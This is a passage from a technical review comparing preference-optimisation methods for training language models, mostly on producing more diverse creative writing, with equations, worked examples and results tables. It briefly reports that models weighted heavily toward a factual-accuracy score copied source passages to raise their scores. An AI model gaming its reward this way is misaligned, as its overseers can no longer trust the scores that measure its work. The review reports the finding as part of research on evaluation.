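Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) handles such conflicts explicitly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train on preference labels for one property, such as helpfulness, and take the offset from reward models for the others. With one additional reward model $R$ and a share $\kappa$ of the total weight for the labels, the loss is

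$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{z - (1 - \kappa)\big[R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big]}{\kappa}\right)$$

The best gap is a weighted average of the two objectives:

$$z^* = \kappa \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + (1 - \kappa)\big[R(A) - R(B)\big]$$

Suppose 70% of judges find A more helpful, but a safety model rates B higher by 2. The trained model's preference for A would be 57% at κ = 0.8, 36% at κ = 0.5 and 19% at κ = 0.2. MODPO is the same as ODPO with α = (1 − κ)/κ and β divided by κ, so changing κ also changes how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference model relative to the labels.

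Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using six values of κ. MODPO's trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning with the same weighted rewards. MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On questions that required long answers, it took 9.4 GPU-hours, compared with 34.0. MODPO also beat a simpler method that mixed two labelled datasets, although that method weighted the loss for each whole dataset, not for individual winners.

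The evaluation relied on automatic judges. The paper reports that when the score for factual accuracy had a large weight, some models copied passages from the source text to avoid mistakes.

In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) argue that MODPO breaks down when the score contradicts the label. Ignoring the division by κ, the pull on a single pair is $\sigma(m - z)$. If the loser's score is 3 higher than the winner's and α = 1, the pull starts at 0.05, a tenth of its usual size. The pull can approach zero but never turn negative, so the pair never moves the model towards the loser.

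This objection is too strong for data in which judges disagree, because the same pair also appears in the opposite order, with a pull of 0.95, and the model can reach the intended compromise. But most preference datasets contain each pair in only one order. In those datasets, a strongly conflicting score removes the pair's influence, and any reversal has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

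### A penalty on length

A score can also represent something the developer wants less of. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studies length, which DPO tends to inflate. In the paper's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%, but a model trained with plain DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

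Subtracting $\alpha |y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and repeating the DPO derivation gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = -\log \sigma\big(z + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,(r(x, y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

The plus sign before the winner's length in the penalty means that a longer winner needs a smaller gap, since the term written as an offset is $-\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$. With α = 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.73 if the winner is 100 tokens shorter. With the same α and β = 0.1, each extra token lowers a response's relative probability by about 10% at the optimum. The equivalent pair weight is $e^{-\alpha |y|}$.

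Park and colleagues tested the penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred ones in the data. They could also shorten answers by raising β to 0.5, but that holds the whole model closer to the reference, whereas the penalty restrains only length. Penalised models with a smaller β produced answers of similar length to those from the β = 0.5 runs, and won almost 20% more often on dialogue and almost 15% more often on summaries.

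Compared with plain DPO at the same β, however, the changes in win rate were not statistically significant. Later results are also modest. For four chat models, *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' preference for long answers. Length-regularised DPO scored 40.3, 21.4, 51.6 and 68.3, against 40.2, 20.3, 51.9 and 70.4 for plain DPO.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood instead of adding a length penalty, and reports outputs 10–40% shorter. For a developer working with creativity scores, the penalty is most useful alongside another score, for instance to counter a quality model's bias towards long answers.

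### A separate likelihood term

Unified preference optimisation (UPO) takes the score out of the comparison between winner and loser. To an ordinary preference loss, it adds a term that raises the likelihood of every response in the data, whether it won or lost, by an amount that depends on the response's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \rho \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} e^{\,\alpha A(x, y)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A(x, y) = R(x, y) - V(x)$$

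$R$ is the score, and $V(x)$ is a small network's estimate of a typical score for the prompt. The advantage $A = R - V(x)$ is positive for responses that score above this estimate. The constant ρ sets the strength of the term. If this term were the whole objective, the optimal model would be the data distribution reweighted by $e^{\alpha A/\beta}$.

With a DPO loss added, the optimum is a compromise that depends on ρ. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 1. Judges prefer A 70% of the time, but the exponential weights are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. The model's probability of A is then

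$$\frac{0.7 + 0.5\rho}{1 + 2.5\rho}$$

The separate term gives a weighted average of the judges' target of 70% and the score's target of 20%. The result is 60% at ρ = 0.1, 34% at ρ = 1 and close to 20% when ρ is very large. An offset with the same exponential weights would instead multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by one quarter, which gives 37%.

UPO can make a losing response more likely. At β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes the loser's log-probability with a weight of −0.05. If ρ = 0.1 and the loser has an exponential weight of 2, the likelihood term adds 0.2, for a net upward push of 0.15. Both terms push up the winner's log-probability, which also counters DPO's tendency to lower both responses together.

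Badrinath and colleagues compared methods on five models of 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, with scores for safety and simple wording. UPO's preference loss was KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs. The averages over all five models were:

| Method | GPT-4 win rate against preferred answers | Safety violations on the riskiest 10% of prompts | Reading grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
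| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 8.7 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.7 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |

MODPO barely improved on DPO. The preferred response was less safe than the rejected one in 22% of pairs and harder to read in 54%, so the scores and labels often conflicted, and offsets have little effect when they do.

But the comparison with plain DPO also favours UPO for a reason unrelated to the scores. Plain DPO left the models worse than supervised fine-tuning did, and the smaller ones often gave rambling answers five to ten times the normal length. UPO's likelihood term is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so it probably prevents some of this damage. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, UPO reduced violations by 8 points and raised the win rate by about 3 points.

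Promoting losing responses is also risky when the score measures creativity. Training could greatly increase the probability of a garbled response with high perplexity, even though human raters rejected it.

### Fitting the gap to a target

The losses described so far, apart from UPO's extra term, keep widening the gap when a pair appears in only one order. A squared error gives the gap a finite target instead:

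$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = \big(z - [R(y_1) - R(y_2)]\big)^2$$

The optimum is $z^* = R(y_1) - R(y_2)$. The loss doesn't depend on which response won, so the score can fully overturn a label. If a reward model scores the human-preferred response 0.5 lower than the other, training moves the gap towards −0.5. The language model also inherits the reward model's mistakes, because no human label corrects them.

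Zhou and colleagues show that offsets can do nearly the same job. They assign the winner by a coin flip and let the offset supply all the information. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss for a target $m$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(z - m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(m - z) \;\approx\; \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{8}(z - m)^2$$

The approximation holds near the target, but farther away the loss grows in proportion to the error, so a single extreme score has less influence than under a squared error. Zhou and colleagues used random labels to train a model on scores for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. It achieved better trade-offs among the scores than reinforcement learning did. However, they used the same reward models for training and grading, and the accuracy and completeness scores can both rise when a model copies its source.

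*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which fits every pair's gap to the same target, one half. This keeps gaps from growing without limit but ignores whether the preferred response won narrowly or clearly. In the paper's summarisation experiment, IPO performed far worse than the other methods.

ξ-DPO (2026) also uses one target for all pairs, but derives it from the data. It doesn't need a reference model. With $a$ as a response's average log-probability per token, it defines the gap as

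$$\frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. For averages of −1.0 and −1.5, the gap is 0.2. Fan and colleagues measure this gap for every pair before training and set the target at the 95th or 99.9th percentile. The loss is the squared shortfall, and it almost stops acting once a pair exceeds the target.

This last feature was essential. With an ordinary squared error, which pulls large gaps back down to the target, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. This suggests that symmetric regression can hurt performance, although the experiment used one common target, not a separate reward gap for each pair. ξ-DPO outperformed DPO on all four models in the paper, by 5 to 13 points. It uses no outside score, so steering towards novelty would require a target that rises with the difference in novelty, which the paper does not test.

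### A different strength for each pair

DPO's β can also vary with the data. β-DPO (Wu et al., 2024) raises β for batches with a large average gap and lowers it for batches with a small one. The aim is to learn more from close pairs and avoid overfitting to easy ones.

Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that changing β also changes the size of the gradient, which is initially β/2 with respect to the log-probability gap. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.05 lets the model move further at the optimum but also makes its first steps ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent, the final divergence from the reference model was near zero at β = 0.0005, 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Adam offsets much of this effect when every pair has the same β, but it can't do so within a batch if each pair has its own β, because the gradients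 then differ in size before Adam averages them.

Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) keeps β fixed and changes the pair weight. A reward model first estimates the reward gap $h$ between winner and loser. The weight is

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c \, h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. Suppose the reward gap is 0.5, so that 62% of judges should prefer A, and $c$ = 4. Pairs that A won have a weight of 1.42 and pairs that B won have 0.32. The best gap becomes $c \, h = 2$, and the model learns a preference of 88%.

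Rho gives $z^* = c \, h$ as the optimum for every pair, but this is exact only below the threshold that separates small reward gaps from large ones. Above the threshold, MADPO gives the minority order a weight of 1 to keep training stable, and the optimum becomes $z^* = \log[\sigma(c \, h)/\sigma(-h)]$. For a reward gap of $h = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the stated rule gives 4, but the loss is minimised at 7.98. At the optimum, MADPO therefore sharpens close preferences but barely softens clear ones.

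Rho's results fit this. A language-model judge compared Reddit summaries produced with a 7-billion-parameter model. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO. Against the untrained model, the margin was 80 to 83 points for a version of MADPO that only amplified small gaps, 48 to 52 for one that only dampened large gaps, and 42 to 45 for plain DPO.

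Part of the gain may come from ignoring doubtful labels. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 lower than the rejected one, the weight at $c$ = 4 is 0.07, so the pair has little effect on training. This is useful when the reward model predicts the same preferences as the labels. With a novelty model instead, the formula would discard many pairs just because the preferred response was slightly less novel.

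### The score as an online reward

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training and software scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

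Diversified GRPO applies DDPO's idea to this setting by combining each response's quality reward with its deviation from the others in the group. The table shows three ways to combine them, using four sampled responses as an example.

| Response | Quality | Deviation | Advantage: quality + deviation | Advantage: quality + 2 × deviation | Advantage: quality × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common answer | 1 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
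| Same answer, reworded | 1 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.23 |
| Unusual answer | 1 | 0.6 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| Off-topic text | 0 | 0.9 | −1.31 | 0.30 | −1.15 |

When deviation has the larger weight, training promotes the off-topic text and suppresses two good answers. Multiplication avoids this as long as the quality score detects irrelevant text. The correctness check that Chen and colleagues first used did not detect it.

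Deviation depends on what else the model writes, so the combined reward is not a fixed function of the response. If it were, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would have the same ideal model as an offset, with $\alpha s$ added to the reward. Instead, an unusual answer loses its high score once the model gives it often, and the incentive shifts to other answers. This feedback requires generating and scoring text at every step. In DDPO and CrPO, an answer keeps its original score throughout training, even if it becomes the model's usual reply.

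### Choosing among the routes

The methods differ in how they treat the loser's score, whether the score can override a human label, and what the developer has to tune.

| Route | Does the loser's score count? | Can the score overturn a label? | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair weight from the winner's score (DDPO, CrPO) | No, except in normalisation | Not on one pair, but across many comparisons | Normalisation, injection weights, β |
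| Offset (ODPO, MODPO, length penalty) | Yes | Not on one pair, but across many comparisons | α or κ, the scale of the score, β |
| Separate likelihood term (UPO) | Yes, independently of the winner's | Yes, a loser can become more likely | ρ, α, β and the estimate of a typical score |
| Fitting a reward gap | Yes | Yes, completely | Scale of the target, β |
| Reward-dependent pair weight (MADPO) | Yes, through the reward gap | No, but it can nearly remove a pair | Range, threshold and sharpness of $c$, β |
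| Online reward (diversified GRPO) | Every sampled response has a score | There are no labels to overturn | Weight of the score, group size, KL penalty |

For a creativity score and a dataset with one label per pair, an offset is the closest substitute for the pair weights in DDPO and CrPO. It keeps the human filter and partly fixes the weights' neglect of the loser. If the winner and loser are equally unusual, the offset is zero and the pair has only its ordinary influence.

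The offset only partly protects an unusual response that loses to an ordinary one. Training still pushes the model towards the ordinary response, but less strongly. The experiments with ODPO, MODPO and UPO used scores for sentiment, toxicity, helpfulness, accuracy and reading level, so they do not show how well any of these methods would work with scores for novelty or deviation.

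## Experiments with a diversity score alone

Developers usually apply DPO as one of several training stages, which makes it hard to tell how much variety each stage removes. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the stages using OLMo, an open model family whose developers publish a copy from every stage. They used four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model: the pretrained base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check. Each copy continued the same human-written stories from points between 40% and 90% of the way through, five times per point.

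The table gives results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*. The first measure is how unevenly a text moves between topics, so it is high for a story that stays on one subject and then jumps to another. The other two use style embeddings to measure how much the writing style varies.

| Writer | Unevenness of topic shifts | Style variance across stories (human = 1) | Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) |
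|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 | – |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 1.00 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 | 0.37–0.43 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.37–0.43 |

SFT removed most of the style variance across stories, but the base model's six-fold excess over human writers partly reflects erratic output. The prompt format also changed between base and SFT, because the base model received bare story text and the others received an instruction. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, and the variance among continuations of the same opening fell by about half. RLVR then changed little.

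Li and colleagues call this evidence geometric, meaning that it shows where each stage's output lies relative to human writing but doesn't identify the cause. The DPO stage introduces both new preference data and a new loss, and either could make the fiction less diverse.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that DPO's share of the lost diversity varies greatly with the training data. They studied two lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that go through the same three training stages with different data. Averaged over 15 tasks, DPO removed 23% of the base model's semantic diversity in the Instruct line, which answers directly, but only 4% in the Think line, which reasons before answering. The Think line had already lost 62% during SFT, where it learned from the output of just two teacher models, while the Instruct line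 had lost 38% by the end of SFT. The Think line finished with 34% of the original diversity and the Instruct line with 38%. Changing only the DPO loss function may therefore leave most of the drop in diversity in place.

On Reddit writing prompts, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, compared with about 2.6 for 16 samples from either finished model. A language-model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. DDPO is meant to achieve that gain in quality while losing less variety.

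### The DDPO experiments

Chung and colleagues took their data from the Reddit community r/WritingPrompts, where users post prompts and others reply with stories. After filtering, they had 421,330 training stories, averaging 502 words, for 95,805 prompts. They first paired stories whose votes differed by at least five, then used smaller differences, and discarded ties. The story with more upvotes was the winner in each pair.

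The experiments used the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, without instruction tuning. Each model had one epoch of SFT on the stories, then three epochs of DPO or DDPO at β = 0.1. The three DDPO variants weighted winners by semantic deviation, by style deviation, or by the geometric mean of the two.

In the test, each model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A reward model that the researchers had trained to predict Reddit votes scored the stories' quality. Diversity was the average cosine distance among the four stories, measured with one embedding model for meaning and another for style. The same two embedding models were also used to compute the training weights, so the test can confirm only that DDPO increases these distances.

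Weighting by one kind of deviation raised that kind of diversity above plain DPO's, and the combined variant raised both. Quality fell below plain DPO's in two of the six cases (Llama with semantic deviation and Mistral with style deviation) and stayed level or rose in the other four. Neither kind of deviation lowered quality in both models, so these results are no general reason to avoid either. Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added the weights to ORPO.

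Llama with the combined weights did best. Its semantic diversity was close to that of human stories for the same prompts, and its style diversity was slightly lower. Its quality score was slightly below GPT-4o's when GPT-4o received its own earlier stories and an instruction to write something very different from them.

The other instruction-tuned models tested, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 (leading models in early 2025), all scored high on quality but low on diversity. Every model that Chung and colleagues trained was more diverse, even those trained with plain SFT or plain DPO. They suggest that the variety of human stories in the training data may explain this. Only the comparison with plain DPO isolates the effect of the deviation weights.

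In the published examples for the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", all four of GPT-4o's stories concern a new leader's self-doubt. The combined DDPO model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. These stories vary much more, but the one-sentence summaries of the second and third mention no king or leader. The deviation weights do not reward staying close to the prompt.

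Small differences in the quality scores mean little, because the reward model's predictions for unseen stories had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the actual votes. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that votes are noisy, since a decent story can get few votes because few people read it.

### The human comparison

Human judges compared the combined Llama-based DDPO model with GPT-4o and with plain DPO. In each comparison, they saw two sets of four stories and chose which set had the best story and which was more diverse. Three judges assessed each comparison, and the majority decided.

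| Comparison | Set with the best story | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| DDPO against plain DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

In the remaining cases, the judges did not decide for either side. Chung and colleagues report that three of the four differences are statistically significant at p < 0.001. The exception is quality against plain DPO, where p is above 0.1.

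The comparison with plain DPO matters more for assessing the deviation weights than the one with GPT-4o, but it is less reliable. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For diversity, it was 0.95 against GPT-4o but only 0.12 against DPO, so individual judges often disagreed about which set was more varied.

The significance test also treats the two percentages as if they came from separate groups, although they come from the same comparisons. The published percentages and p-values are consistent with 50 comparisons. If there were 50, a sign test, which ignores ties, gives a p-value of about 0.01 for diversity against DPO, which is still significant but less so than the paper reports.

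All five judges co-wrote the paper. They didn't know which model had written which set, but they knew what the method was meant to achieve, and a practised reader could probably recognise GPT-4o's habits. They read summaries instead of full stories, because reading eight stories per comparison would have been too demanding. A summary conveys the plot but doesn't show clumsy sentences, contradictions or missing endings. The verdicts on quality therefore concern the ideas more than the writing, and the test couldn't measure style diversity.

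### Few responses per prompt

Collecting many human stories for each prompt is expensive. Chung and colleagues therefore retrained Llama with a cap on the number of responses per prompt and compared the combined DDPO variant with plain DPO at each cap. When the cap was above four, DDPO remained more diverse than DPO, and its quality was similar or slightly lower. With at most four responses, its quality dropped.

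The researchers suspected the zero weights from min-max scaling, which remove a larger share of the responses when a prompt has few. They tried two remedies at the cap of four:

| Change to DDPO | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Raise all weights below 0.1 to 0.1 | About the same as plain DPO | Lower than without the change, especially in meaning, but still above plain DPO |
| Choose the highest-quality responses as winners | Higher than plain DPO | Lower than without the change, but still well above plain DPO |

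The first result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because a minimum weight also makes the weights more equal. That brings training closer to plain DPO, which could restore some quality by itself. The second remedy works even though it leaves the zero weights in place, which suggests that the quality of the heavily weighted winners also matters. When a prompt has only four responses, a mediocre winner can receive most of the weight just for differing from the others.

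The minimum-weight remedy needs no extra data, whereas selecting better winners requires a larger pool of stories.

### Selecting pairs instead of weighting them

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss unchanged and use diversity to choose the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt from the model and grade each with a reward model.
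2. Form a set of good responses, whose rewards lie within a chosen percentage of the reward range from the top, and a set of bad ones, within the same percentage from the bottom.
3. Pair the most diverse good response, as the winner, with the least diverse bad response, as the loser.

For example, if the rewards run from 1 to 9 and the percentage is 25%, the good set contains responses with a reward of at least 7, and the bad set contains those with a reward of at most 3.

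| Response | Reward | Diversity | If the best is paired with the worst | In DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.2 | Winner | Not used |
| B | 8.5 | 0.7 | Not used | Winner |
| C | 6.0 | 0.9 | Not used | Not used |
| D | 2.5 | 0.1 | Not used | Loser |
| E | 1.0 | 0.6 | Loser | Not used |

DivPO selects a much less common winner, with a reward half a point lower. Unlike DDPO, it also protects E, an unusual response that ordinary pair selection would make less likely.

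Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity by how improbable a response is under the model, by how rare its words are, or by asking a language model to pick the most and least diverse responses. The first measure resembles CrPO's surprise score and can also favour gibberish. In DivPO, however, gibberish can become a winner only if the reward model scores it nearly as high as the best response.

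In one experiment, models generated random characters, each with a name, a birthplace and an occupation. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. With training on newly generated responses, DivPO made the three attributes up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did, with better quality. The paper also reports 74.6% more diverse stories, with win rates similar to the standard baselines. In one of the story tasks, the model wrote only five keywords for a given title, not a full story.

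Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with DDPO on the Reddit data. DivPO was usually slightly more diverse than plain DPO but always less diverse than DDPO. Its quality tended to be slightly higher, which the researchers attribute to its choosing the best winners and worst losers.

The Reddit data put DivPO at a disadvantage. DivPO can discard responses only when a prompt has more than the cap allows, and at least three quarters of the prompts have four stories or fewer. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, sampled 100 responses per title for the keyword task. The comparison therefore supports using DDPO for small, fixed collections of human writing, but it does not show which method is better when the model can easily generate a large pool of responses.

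### A rerun on less data

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) ran DDPO with the original code as a baseline for their own method, DIVLM. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the human stories for 3,000 prompts, about 3% of the original number, and limited responses to 700 tokens. They also ran DQO, Chen and colleagues' determinant method.

A language model and a few simple rules graded each story on coherence, completeness, relevance to the prompt and absence of remarks outside the story. Three people then rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper defines cosine distance as half the usual value, and human stories for the same prompts average 0.297 on this measure.

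| Model | Average automatic quality | Complete stories | Cosine distance | Human rating, quality | Human rating, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | 0.92 | 72.6% | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.98 | 98.3% | 0.135 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 1.7% | 0.236 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| DIVLM | 0.99 | 98.5% | 0.226 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

DDPO's stories differed most from one another and were by far the worst. Almost none had a proper ending, and 60% contained text that didn't belong to the story. Chung and colleagues' judges read summaries, so they could easily have missed faults like these.

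The rerun is a serious warning about using DDPO on a small dataset, but it doesn't show that the deviation weights caused the failure, because it has no plain DPO model for comparison. DQO started from Meta's instruction-tuned model, while DDPO started from the pretrained one and had to learn the whole task from Reddit stories. Those stories average about 500 words in the original dataset, not far below the 700-token limit, so the limit probably cut many short. Reddit authors may also add notes to their readers, which a model would learn to imitate.

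DIVLM's intermediate results support this reading. After its first training phase, on passages from books, the model finished only 11% of its stories. Reinforcement learning that rewarded complete stories then raised the figure to 98.5%, and DDPO has no comparable stage.

DDPO's average distance was 75% greater than DQO's, but people rated its diversity only slightly higher. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that readers give less credit for variety when the individual stories are poor.

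### Variety that embeddings miss

Another explanation is that embedding distance captures only some of the variety that readers notice. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos tested this by training a version of DIVLM to increase cosine distance. The standard version is instead rewarded for varying genre, tone, style and character names across stories.

The two versions reached nearly the same distance, 0.230 and 0.226. But the version trained on distance had a less even spread of tones, scoring 0.36 compared with the standard version's 0.67. It also had a less even spread of styles (whether description, action or dialogue dominates a story), scoring 0.24 compared with 0.64. The standard version had an advantage on these scores because it trained on them directly. Even so, the version trained on distance had less variety of style than the original Llama Instruct model, which scored 0.29.

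*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports a similar problem. Emotional arcs (the rise and fall of feeling over a story) and types of opening became less varied even when training was meant to preserve diversity. The abstract doesn't name the training methods, so the finding isn't evidence against DDPO in particular. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data.

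DDPO could well have this problem. Suppose Reddit readers favour stories that open with dialogue and end sadly. The winners for one prompt might be about a dog, a robot and a widow, so their embeddings would be far apart and some would get large weights. Training would then reinforce the shared opening and ending along with the varied subjects. DDPO's normalisation makes this worse, because min-max scaling within a prompt removes whatever all the responses have in common. If every story for a prompt ends sadly, the sad endings don't affect the weights.

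Li and colleagues' data show that such changes can be large. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of the sentences in human continuations of *New Yorker* stories, but in only 7.5% of those in the model's continuations after its full training. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 29% to 45%. Stories could become this much emotionally flatter and still differ from one another just as much in subject matter.

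### Alternatives from 2026

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces REDIPO, which, like DivPO, keeps DPO and changes the pairs. REDIPO draws responses from both the base model and the instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model rewrites the base model's responses, and a filter removes unsafe or off-task ones. The pairs then favour responses that add variety. REDIPO can therefore use the base model's greater range, which DDPO can't do because its training data are fixed.

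DIVLM moves further from DPO. It first trains the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restores instruction-following by adding 60% of the parameter difference between the original instruction-tuned and base models. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward variety within groups of ten stories, but only for stories that pass a quality threshold.

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on 12,000 examples, without a diversity term or preference pairs. Software writes the examples by switching token by token between the base model and the instruction-tuned model. The base model supplies tokens where the choice is uncertain, and the instruction-tuned model supplies the rest, including punctuation. Special markers surround the base model's passages. After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned model inserts the markers itself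 and writes more freely between them.

The researchers tested this method against an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained with CrPO:

| Model | Cosine distance | Difference in plot structure | Relevance to the prompt (1–5) | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.309 | 0.366 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| CrPO | 0.350 | 0.514 | 3.09 | 6.09 |
| CreativeInstruct | 0.458 | 0.545 | 3.39 | 6.65 |

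A language model estimated the difference in plot structure by reducing each story to a diagram of characters and events and counting the changes needed to turn one diagram into another. CreativeInstruct's stories were more diverse than CrPO's and scored higher on quality, but both methods made the stories less relevant to their prompts. The gains in distance did not hold for every model. With Qwen3 8B, CreativeInstruct had a cosine distance of 0.369, compared with 0.399 for the unmodified model. Human annotators rated CreativeInstruct's stories more creative than those of the ordinary instruction-tuned models in 70.3% of comparisons.

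*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* starts even earlier. It pretrains models on documents annotated with descriptions of their content, then preserves the variety of those descriptions during later training. This is practical only for developers who pretrain their own models. The paper also reports that the trade-off between following instructions and semantic diversity gets worse as models grow, whereas Chung and colleagues tested DDPO only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

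## Experiments with four scores and varied weights

DDPO's experiments covered one property and one kind of writing. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested CrPO's four scores, alone and in combination, on tasks ranging from unusual uses for a rope to scientific hypotheses. They also trained a plain DPO model on the same human answers, which lets readers separate the effect of the scores from that of the data.

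### The MuCE dataset

The training data come from MuCE (Multitask Creativity Evaluation), a collection of answers that people gave in psychological tests of creativity. The researchers asked colleagues in the field for data and searched the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The final dataset has 245,030 answers to 587 prompts across 25 tasks and 11 languages. About 43% of the data had never been public, so language models are unlikely to have seen those answers.

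In one task, people had to think of an unusual use for a knife. "Weapon" got a low rating, while inventing knife characters and making a film about them got a high rating. Some highly rated answers contain spelling mistakes, such as "innivating" in a proposal for reducing air pollution, which confirms that the surprise score can reward errors as well as ideas.

Every answer had at least two raters, and some had as many as 75. A search algorithm picked the most consistent and informative raters for each source dataset and dropped the others. For the preference pairs, Ismayilzada and colleagues used only English answers on which all the remaining raters agreed. This filter reduces noise, but it also removes ideas that some raters liked very much and others dismissed. The researchers acknowledge that it may hide genuine disagreement.

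The 42,058 pairs are spread very unevenly across tasks:

| Task | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions, hypotheses and experiment designs | 16,732 | 40% |
| Consequences of an imagined event | 10,865 | 26% |
| Everyday problems | 5,601 | 13% |
| Unusual uses for objects | 4,388 | 10% |
| Stories, essays and metaphors | 2,347 | 6% |
| Design problems, questions about objects and word associations | 1,701 | 4% |
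| Revenge and sabotage ("malevolent problems") | 424 | 1% |

The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each on 5,285 highly rated answers and then trained it on the pairs with plain DPO or CrPO. Four CrPO models used a single score each, three combined quality with one other score, one combined novelty, diversity and surprise, and one used all four scores.

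For the main test, each model answered 14 new prompts 16 times, or 224 answers per model. Five prompts came from tasks in the training pairs. The other nine asked for poems or sentence endings, two tasks that the pairs did not include.

### Results for single and combined scores

Each single-score model performed best on the property it was trained for. Mistral's results followed the same pattern as Llama's. The table gives the Llama figures. The plain DPO row is approximate because it comes from the ranges of the plots in the injection-weight experiments.

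| Model | Novelty | Diversity | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, before training | 0.05 | 0.21 | 46 | 31.6 |
| Plain DPO | about 0.09 | 0.36–0.40 | 70–90 | 28–34 |
| CrPO, novelty | 0.10 | 0.36 | 72 | 32.6 |
| CrPO, diversity | 0.09 | 0.46 | 116 | 30.4 |
| CrPO, surprise | 0.08 | 0.44 | 231 | 27.4 |
| CrPO, all except quality | 0.09 | 0.43 | 120 | 29.2 |
| CrPO, all four | 0.09 | 0.39 | 97 | 33.5 |

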